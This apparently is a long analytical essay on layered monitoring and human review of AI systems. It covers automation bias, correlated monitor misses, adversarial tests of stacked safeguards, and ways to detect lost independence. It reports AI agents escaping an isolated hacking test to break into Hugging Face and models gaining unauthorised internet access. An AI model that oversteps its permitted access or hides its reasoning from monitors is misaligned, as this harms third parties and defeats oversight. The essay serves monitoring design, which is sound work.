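| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Miss rate | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The result met the trial's aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

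The lower miss rate was statistically significant, but most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. The miss rate is the number of interval cancers divided by all cancers, so it falls whenever screening finds more, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Some of the extra cancers might never have made anyone ill. The European panel considers this unlikely to be the main explanation, because most of these cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

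A second person is therefore not always the best second check. Most of the women in the AI group had one radiologist and a program instead of two radiologists, and the group did at least as well. The trial can't show how much the radiologists relied on the program, because it had no group in which the program ran but the radiologists couldn't see its findings.

### When the reader sees the machine's opinion

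People sometimes rely too much on an automated system, which psychologists call automation bias, and sometimes reject good advice because it comes from an algorithm. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that both tendencies can keep a person and a program from catching each other's errors.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy even among the most experienced radiologists, who classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell further, from about 80% to 20%.

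Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, used a real commercial program and mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists shared the double reading and consensus discussion. They first read the images without the program, then read them again six weeks later with its scores and markings.

| | Without the program | With the program |
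|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, of 379 | 72 | 95 |
| Healthy women recalled, of 379 | 124 | 53 |
| Average time for double reading | 21 seconds | 13 seconds |

With the program, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed before, but missed 39 they had found. After seeing the program's result, individual radiologists changed 168 readings from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. Of those 168 readings, 57 were of women who had cancer. The radiologists were most easily swayed when the signs were subtle.

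The radiologists also recalled 71 fewer healthy women, so this was not simply a loss. Researchers in an earlier study had chosen the program's threshold to match the false alarm rate of the average radiologist in ordinary screening, and the radiologists in the experiment moved towards that rate. If the hospital had instead kept the radiologists' original verdicts and recalled every woman whom either they or the program flagged, it would have missed at most 72 cancers, because the program could only have added to what the radiologists found. Seeing the program's opinion could also lead them to abandon correct findings. But keeping the verdicts separate would have meant recalling at least 124 healthy women instead of 53.

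The study had only three radiologists, who always read without the program first, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The direction of the effect is still a reason to be careful about showing a reviewer the monitor's verdict. If the pharmacist sees a green tick from the output check beside a reply, she may dismiss a doubt she would otherwise have followed up.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes three possible backups, none of which worked.

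The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer stop in time without exceeding its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when that would only soften a collision, and to rely on the operator instead.

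The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup turned this off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies regarded the two systems as incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Later simulations covered 20 variations of the woman's movements. With Volvo's braking on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

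Until autumn 2017, each test car carried a second operator, who recorded events on a laptop. Uber then simplified the recording with a tablet and made it part of the driver's job, which allowed the company to run more cars. Although watching the road had not been the second operator's main job, the NTSB concluded that removing this person gave the remaining operator more to do and took away a layer of protection.

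The remaining operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

This case confused the software, but it would have been easy for an attentive person. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer who drove the car slowly towards the site could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The operator had a clear view for the whole 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been watching. Designers hope for this kind of difference between the software and its human backup, but it didn't help here because the operator was not looking.

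The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system in control. The NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely needs help. So a human backup may not be independent of the primary system even if they share none of its faults, because a system that usually works well makes them less attentive when it fails.

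A camera in the car filmed the operator, so Uber could have noticed the problem. But the company rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, it had identified 18 operators who broke its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

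When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had solved the radar problem and kept Volvo's braking on. It put a second person back in the car, who was now explicitly required to watch the road too. A new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB welcomed these changes but said they only began to address the deficiencies.

### How a second checker can make the first less careful

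Adding a checker, for example by bringing back the second operator, can backfire. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that extra guards might make the sites less secure.

One of his reasons was common-mode error. Any new guard could secretly be working for the attackers, and one traitor might be enough to defeat the rest. Another was social shirking, where each guard tries less hard because others are there. The third was overcompensation, where people take bigger risks because they feel better protected.

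Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect each other's performance but questions how much. In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compares this with versions in which each additional guard leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. If each of n guards has effectiveness e, the chance that at least one stops an attack is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the three versions.

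| Guards | Each extra guard takes off 15 points | Each leaves the others with 85% | Each leaves the others with 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in all three versions. The versions differ on the effect of adding more guards after that, and Bunn notes that there was no public data to choose between them. He finds Sagan's subtraction the less plausible assumption, because people experienced in guarding such sites employ large forces and evidently don't expect six guards to be useless. He adds that guards might run away if they think they would lose a fight, so having more colleagues could make each guard braver.

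In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But the simulation relies on assumptions about shirking, so it can't show how much real guards shirk.

The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose a pharmacist reads every reply before it goes out and catches 75% of the harmful ones. The pharmacy adds a second pharmacist, and each starts to skim because she expects the other to catch what she misses. If each now catches 50%, and they miss replies independently, together they still catch 75%, and the pharmacy pays twice as much for the same protection. If they skim any faster, or tend to miss the same replies, together they catch fewer harmful replies than the first pharmacist did alone.

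A human reviewer may well check replies less carefully because a model judge is also checking them, though the judge won't become less thorough because a person has been added. The judge also makes the reviewer's work duller by leaving fewer harmful replies to find. If one reply in 100 is harmful and an automatic check removes 90% of those, a pharmacist who reads the rest will find a harmful reply only about once in 1,000.

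Overcompensation may already be happening with coding agents. Vorwerck reports that with auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro runs three or four sessions at once, and left one working from ten at night until five in the morning. Going by the tester study, replacing a typical reviewer with the judge cuts the share of dangerous commands that get through from 86.4% to 11.0%, or to about an eighth. If people then gave the agents so much more work and freedom that they attempted eight times as many dangerous commands, about as many would get through as before. The extra work the agents do may still make that worthwhile, but it would not be an improvement in safety.

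### Judging before seeing the verdict

One remedy is to make reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's. The machine's verdict can then add to their findings but can't lead them to drop any.

Screening programmes can work this way. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists and a program read each examination and the radiologists couldn't see the program's result. An examination went to the consensus meeting if the program's score was above a set limit, even if neither radiologist had selected it. The three readers did better than conventional reading. Adding any third reader might have produced some of that improvement, so the study does not show how much keeping the readings separate contributed.

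Reviewers take longer when they judge separately. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, seeing the program's opinion cut reading time by 38%. Judging separately also doesn't help a reviewer who isn't concentrating. Anthropic's testers reviewed every command without seeing the judge's verdict, and they still approved 86% of the dangerous ones.

In many products, reviewers can infer the output check's verdict from which replies they are sent. If the pharmacist receives only replies that the check has flagged, she knows its verdict before she reads them. Hiding the verdict works only if her queue also contains replies that the check has passed.

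### Fewer and weightier decisions

Tired reviewers approve more, so it makes sense to ask them less often. But reviewers who see only what the monitor flags can clear its false alarms and never see its misses. The second stage of auto mode's judge has the same limitation. For a person to be a backup, the choice of cases they review must not depend only on the monitor's verdict. The pharmacy could send its pharmacist every reply that concerns a child under two, whether or not the output check flags it.

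Some programmers already divide their work like this. Vorwerck describes the engineer at Gusto who checks each step on live infrastructure, and another at Nuro who uses auto mode for all his own code. But he reads each comment before it is sent when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The evidence that people do better with fewer decisions is encouraging but indirect. Anthropic's testers were more than three times as likely to block a dangerous command early in a session as after 50 requests. Yet even early on, they missed about five in six, so shorter sessions alone would not have made them good reviewers. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people think harder about larger decisions, but users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting something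 different.

Reviewers also seem to behave differently when serious cases are common. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used mammograms from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The original radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer. In the experiment, where half the women had cancer, the radiologists recalled 81% of those with cancer even without the program. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and became more willing to flag an image.

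That is more a change of threshold than an improvement in skill. The experiment's radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original radiologists but also recalled 124 healthy women instead of six. They were different people and lacked the earlier images and medical histories. An operator who sends a reviewer only the riskiest cases should expect more catches and more false alarms. This is worthwhile when each false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a miss could poison a child.

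### Planted cases

An operator can check whether reviewers are paying attention by mixing in cases with known answers. Anthropic's study did this and measured a miss rate, which can't be calculated from the number of approvals. With only one planted case per person, an operator can estimate the group's miss rate but not an individual's. Estimating one reviewer's miss rate to within 10 percentage points takes around 60 planted cases if the true rate is about 20%.

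Bunn recommended something similar for nuclear guards. American nuclear sites already held exercises in which mock attackers tried to break in, using equipment like laser tag gear. The exercises had exposed many weaknesses, and Bunn proposed using them to measure how performance changes with the number of guards. But the guards knew when an exercise was taking place, so they were unlikely to shirk during it. He also wanted independent teams to design the exercises, because guards would be reluctant to consider that they might be shirking.

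Planted cases for reviewers should therefore arrive unannounced and look like real ones. The system must also prevent an approved test case from having any real effect, as Anthropic did by changing only the text on the screen. The pharmacy might plant 20 harmful replies for every 1,000 that its pharmacist reads. If the 1,000 include only one real harmful reply, about one in 50 of the replies she sees will be harmful. The mammogram experiment suggests that this could make her more alert as well as measure her performance. But half of the women in that experiment had cancer, so a rate of one in 50 may have a much weaker effect.

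The measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. (Estimating the misses that nobody thought of is a problem for monitoring in operation.)

### The two-person check in the AI Act

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a second human check for high-risk systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. An organisation may act on a match only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

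The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July.

The word "separately" matters because a second officer who sees that the first has confirmed a match may simply agree. Article 14(4) also requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems can remain aware of automation bias. But the two-person rule doesn't require the organisation to hide the system's confidence score, and both officers know the system has found a match, since that is why they are reviewing it.

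The two officers will also tend to find the same matches difficult. Suppose the system produces 1,000 false matches. In 900, the two faces differ noticeably, and each officer wrongly confirms 5%. In the other 100, the faces are almost identical, and each officer wrongly confirms 80%. Each officer then confirms 125 of the 1,000 false matches. If their errors were independent across all 1,000, they would both confirm about 16 of the same matches. If their errors are independent only within each group, they both confirm about 66 of the same matches, and 64 of those are the near-identical faces. A system that searches a large database for the most similar face will produce many false matches between near-identical faces.

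The rule still cuts the number of false matches that lead to action in this example from 125 to 66. An organisation could do better by giving the second officer evidence other than the same two photographs. That officer could find out whether the person was in another city at the time, which doesn't depend on how alike the faces look.

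## How is lost independence noticed after deployment?

A joint test shows which cases two monitors missed on the day it was run. The result can go out of date when customers raise new subjects, a supplier updates a model that both monitors use, one monitor stops running, or somebody starts looking for messages that get past both. OpenAI wrote in an August 2026 report on a serious failure of its own controls that gaps often come from combinations of seemingly unrelated changes. As Saltzer and Schroeder warned, normal use may never reveal that a protection has started to let harmful cases through.

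New subjects are probably the most common cause. Suppose the pharmacy starts selling medicines for pets. Its safety classifier was trained on replies about people, and its model judge follows a policy that mentions only people. Neither monitor has changed, but a reply that gives a dangerous dose for a kitten may now get past both. The rule layer in Yang's test also had trouble with unfamiliar subjects.

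### A different model under the same name

Yang also found that a monitor can change while its settings stay the same. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges for 112 batches of test cases, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 12 of those batches the switch followed a refusal, and in two more the transcript showed a change of version. The other 36 looked normal, and the switch was visible only in a field that recorded which model had answered each call.

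Yang had expected such changes to be rare and planned to base the main analysis on whichever version answered most batches. That would have left only 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so Yang kept all the batches and also reported the two versions separately. The rule layer's misses showed no clear association with either version's misses (φ was 0.05 for Opus 5 and −0.07 for Opus 4.8). The rule layer and the model seem to have stayed about as independent as before, but an operator without the per-call records could not have checked this.

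The switches were also uneven, with Opus 4.8 judging 79% of the harmful actions in the set about cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains, but 32% in the set used to tune the rules. Yang draws no conclusion about the cause, but it may be the fallback described earlier, in which Anthropic passes flagged cyber requests from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. If so, a monitor built on Opus 5 would tend to switch to Opus 4.8 on the cases that look most dangerous. If the agent being checked also runs on Opus 4.8, the same model would be both agent and monitor in those cases.

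A new version can be a much worse monitor than the old one. By the lenient count, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in one collection and 38 in another. How an operator runs a model can also change its verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one collection and 76 in the other. When Yang showed the judges cases one at a time instead of in batches of ten, between 10% and 16% of their verdicts changed.

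A change in the primary system can also weaken a monitor, especially one that reads the system's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to the reward function, which scores the model's behaviour during training. This can teach a model to leave out reasoning that would lower its score, which would give the monitor less evidence. The exposure doesn't prove that Mythos learned to hide anything, but the error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

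### One switch for the block and the record

From May 2025 to April 2026, an Anthropic classifier for biological risks did not run on a system that collected feedback from contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the lapse, which Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report.

*AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), a summary on a personal website, says that about 50,000 people used the system. It traces the lapse to a configuration switch meant for internal testing. The switch turned off both blocking and the log of flagged conversations, so human reviewers received nothing to check.

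An earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, lists real-time classifiers and offline monitoring (later review of stored conversations) as separate safeguards. Separate safeguards can still depend on the same setting, as they did on the contractor system, where one switch removed both the block and the record that might have shown the block was missing.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations. People then read 62 that it had marked as high-risk, leaving out those from authorised testing, and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. This is reassuring about the flagged conversations, but how reassuring it is about the rest depends on how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 missed.

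### Alerts that did not stop the test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an isolated environment when the agents escaped and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities. It was therefore relying on other controls to contain the agents and raise the alarm.

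OpenAI's report gives the sequence of warnings.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Linked it to the test, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert led staff to a compromised internal server | Took the server offline and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not know |
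| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Investigated, and connected its agents to the attack on 20 July |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. That is fair of the break-in itself, but the two earlier alerts did reach people, who investigated them and let testing continue or resume. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand the significance of what the agents were doing.

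Activity on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July. That activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and without it OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had used them mainly for internal coding and not for research tests like this one, so they did not help here. It says the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, Auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. Both claims come from OpenAI's own work after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

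OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. This makes the human response fail closed, but it also interrupts some harmless tests.

Anthropic has also had to extend its monitoring. Its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview says the company hoped to improve its internal monitoring coverage. In August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that offline monitoring now covered most other internal use of its most advanced agents. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

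### When somebody looks for the gap

Ordinary customers find a shared weakness only by chance, but someone who wants a forbidden answer can keep trying and reuse whatever works. Two monitors that rarely miss the same ordinary messages may therefore protect much less well against such a person.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against an automated adversary that knew which safeguard it faced. They argue that people often confuse three separate questions.

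One check is whether the same harms can get past each safeguard. Suppose a pharmacy's AI system is monitored by a rule layer and a model judge. If one message gets a forbidden dose past the rule layer and a different message gets it past the judge, both monitors are vulnerable to the same harm, even though each might have caught the message that got past the other.

Another question is whether two safeguards fail on the same message, which is what φ measured in Yang's test. A third is how much gets past all the safeguards when they run together and an adversary works against all of them. This last figure matters most to an operator facing such an adversary, and neither of the other two determines it.

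The safeguards were a trained classifier, two filters that look for unusual text, two probes that read the protected model's internal activity, an added instruction encouraging the model to refuse, and a method that runs several altered copies of each request and takes a vote. The adversary pursued 100 harmful requests against each safeguard, and Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the process three times.

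### Shared failures with no safeguard present

To interpret the results, Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the adversary against the model with no safeguard. The adversary succeeded on 74% of attempts, and separate runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average φ of 0.62 between runs. With no safeguard involved, this agreement came from the requests, the adversary and the grading.

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the classifier, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These values are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because the experiment could not distinguish any pair's agreement from that of two repeat runs with no safeguard. The average φ for repeat runs was 0.62, based on three estimates that differed by as much as 0.094. Only five pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026.

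Much of the agreement came from case difficulty. After adjustment for how often each request succeeded with no safeguard, the average φ for the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The experiment therefore gave no basis for attributing the shared failures to how the safeguards worked, but it didn't show that the safeguards were independent.

The test on identical messages also gave two safeguards a misleading φ of 1. Neither had blocked any of the 800 messages, so both passed on the model's own answers. Because this score could be mistaken for a perfectly shared weakness, Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison.

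### The parts do not add up

The assembled safeguards did worse than the separate tests predicted.

| | Predicted from separate tests | Measured together |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded, six safeguards without the classifier | 47% | 57% |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven, on a separate set of 400 | 90% | 99.5% |

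The 60% is the share of the 100 harmless requests that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone. Together, the safeguards refused all of these and 23 more that none had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions between the safeguards. Two of the safeguards change the request or the instructions before the model answers, so the safeguards affect one another's results.

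With the classifier included, only about 2% of harmful requests succeeded, but the classifier alone had reduced the figure to 3%. A second automated adversary that worked differently succeeded against the classifier 19% of the time, despite making only about a thirtieth as many attempts per request. An operator who had tested with only the first adversary would have thought the classifier far more dependable than it was.

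These percentages do not apply to current products. The main target was Vicuna-7B and the second was Llama-2-7b-chat, two small models from 2023. Alotaibi and Ahmed deliberately chose a weakly protected main target because they needed safeguards to fail in order to study shared failures. On Llama-2, the seven safeguards together stopped every harmful request but also refused every harmless one, and difficulty explained only 34% of the agreement between safeguards. The study also covered only single messages, not conversations.

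The warning about separate tests is more likely to apply to modern products, because one safeguard in them can also change what the others receive. An operator who expects deliberate attacks should authorise testers to try to defeat the assembled system. The result will apply only to attackers about as capable as the testers.

### Did the monitor run?

The easiest check is to compare the number of replies the pharmacy's assistant sent with the number of verdicts each monitor returned. If the assistant sent 10,000 replies and the output check returned 9,400 verdicts, 600 replies went out unchecked. On Anthropic's contractor system, the same comparison would have shown 133 million conversations and no verdicts.

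The two counts have to come from separate records, because if the switch that disables a monitor also disables the count, they can't be compared. Each record should also include the name of the model that answered, since the name in the settings may be an alias. When Yang requested "deepseek-chat", a model called deepseek-v4-flash answered all 1,638 calls.

Missing verdicts may be concentrated among the harmful cases. When Yang gave Claude Haiku 598 risky commands from the public test set, a filter on the platform stopped every response for 40 of them, less than 7% of the total. In a live product that fails open, those 40 commands would have run unchecked.

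### Sending in cases with known answers

A monitor can become useless while still returning a verdict every time. Operators can check for this by planting known harmful cases in the traffic, as they do with human reviewers.

A few easy cases are enough to reveal a breakdown. Suppose the pharmacy sends five obvious infant doses through its output check every hour, and the check normally catches all of them. If it misses all five, something has almost certainly broken.

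A gradual loss of independence takes many more cases to detect. If two monitors have a joint miss rate of 1%, about three of 300 seeded cases should get past both. If the rate rises to 4%, about 12 will, which would be very unlikely at the old rate. With only 50 cases, the expected number rises from 0.5 to 2, and two joint misses could easily happen by chance at the old rate.

As in any joint test, both monitors have to judge every case. The test cases must also go through every route that real traffic takes. Anthropic could have tested its biological classifier every day on its main products without discovering that the classifier was off on the contractor system.

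Similarly, OpenAI is adding automated programs that regularly test whether its controls work as intended, along with decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them.

Seeded cases become less useful as developers learn from them. If the pharmacy adds a rule each time its monitors miss one, the monitors will soon catch the whole set without necessarily getting better at catching anything else. Some cases should stay hidden from the people who build the monitors, and new ones should come from recent traffic.

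### Where the monitors disagree

When two monitors check the same real traffic, a person can review the cases that only one of them flagged. This finds individual mistakes efficiently, because one monitor must be wrong in each case. It can't find harmful cases that both monitors missed.

A fall in disagreements between two monitors may be a warning that both are missing the same harmful actions, even though it can look like an improvement. In Yang's test, the rule layer and Claude Opus disagreed on 120 of the 560 harmful actions, and both missed another seven. Claude Haiku and Opus disagreed on only 60, but both missed 29. If an operator replaced the rule layer with Haiku, reviewers would have half as many of these disagreements to examine, but about four times as many harmful actions would get past both monitors.

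Disagreements can also fall because both monitors have improved. To tell the difference, the operator needs some estimate of what they both miss.

### Estimating the misses that nobody saw

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a pond by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a tenth of the next catch is marked, they conclude that they marked about a tenth of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, seems ideal for two monitors.

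Let A be the number of harmful cases that the first monitor catches, B the number that the second catches, and the overlap the number that both catch. If the second monitor's catches are independent of the first's, it catches the same share of A as of all harmful cases:

overlap / A = B / total, so total = A × B / overlap.

Anthropic's study of professional testers can be used to check this formula, because Anthropic inserted every dangerous command and knew the total. The judge blocked 937 commands and the testers blocked 143, including 137 that the judge also blocked. The formula gives 937 × 143 ÷ 137, or about 978 dangerous commands. Together the judge and the testers blocked 943, so about 35 should have got past both, but 110 did.

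This large error comes from a slightly larger overlap than independence would produce. If the catches had been independent, both would have blocked about 127 of the same commands instead of 137. The ten extra shared catches are enough to leave 75 misses uncounted.

The same calculation for two of Yang's pairs shows how much the result depends on independence.

| Pair | Caught by first | Caught by second | Caught by both | Predicted to get past both | Actually got past both |
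|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 485 | 501 | 433 | 8 | 7 |
| Haiku and Opus | 501 | 501 | 471 | 2 | 29 |
| Auto mode's judge and the testers | 937 | 143 | 137 | 35 | 110 |

The estimate is good for the rule layer and Opus, whose misses were close to independent, but far too low for the two Claude judges. If two monitors caught exactly the same cases, A, B and the overlap would be equal, and the formula would estimate zero missed cases even though the second monitor had added nothing.

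Monitors usually share more misses than chance would produce, so an operator should treat the estimate as a likely minimum. If the pharmacy's estimate is 35 dangerous replies a month, it still has reason to act, even though the true number may be higher. Someone has to remove the false alarms before the estimate is calculated, because a harmless reply that only one monitor flagged would count as an extra catch and raise the estimate. As with φ, both monitors must judge all the traffic.

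### Reading what nobody flagged

People can count shared misses directly by reading a sample of the traffic that no monitor flagged. This doesn't require any assumption about independence, but it takes a lot of reading when harmful cases are rare.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant sends a million replies a month, and 100 harmful ones get past both monitors. A pharmacist who reads 1,000 of the month's replies, chosen at random, has about a 90% chance of finding none of the harmful ones.

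She can get a better estimate by reading more of the replies where harm is likely. Suppose 20,000 of the replies concern children under two, and these include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. A random sample of 1,000 of those replies should contain about four harmful ones. Multiplying by 20 gives the right total of 80, although a count of four is compatible with a total anywhere from about 20 to 200. She should also read some of the other replies, because otherwise the pharmacy would not discover that its monitors miss harmful replies about doses for kittens.

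A model can read much more than a person can. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for tests in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. A configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet, although Claude had been told it had no access. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July 2026 and found a fourth in August, seven months after it happened. Stored records made the search possible, but it came far too late to prevent the access.

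A model used for such a search may also miss what the monitors miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared their automated grader with a human annotator on 618 answers, most of them chosen because the grader had been inconsistent or had declined to judge. The grader recognised only 69% of the answers the annotator considered harmful. The annotator, who was one of the two researchers, gave the same verdict on 93% of the answers he or she reread later. People also make grading mistakes, but monitors can look better than they are when only a model has read the sample.

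### Testing again after a change

An operator who has kept a labelled test set can rerun both monitors on it whenever something changes, such as either monitor, the primary system, the policy, or how cases are sent to the judge. Suppliers may change a model without notice, so the operator also needs to repeat the test on a schedule.

Results vary between runs even when nothing has changed, so one repeat is not enough. On Llama-2, the φ between Alotaibi and Ahmed's first two runs without a safeguard was 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. A third run had a φ of only 0.24 and 0.17 with the earlier two, so that apparently clear result no longer held.

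The number of joint misses is a better guide than φ alone. When Yang added the pack of cloud rules to the rule layer, φ between the rule layer and each judge rose on the cloud set, from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.08 and 0.27 by the lenient count. The same number of harmful actions got past each pair as before, because the new rules caught only actions that the judges already caught. An operator who watched φ alone might have read the rise as a loss of independence and removed a harmless update.
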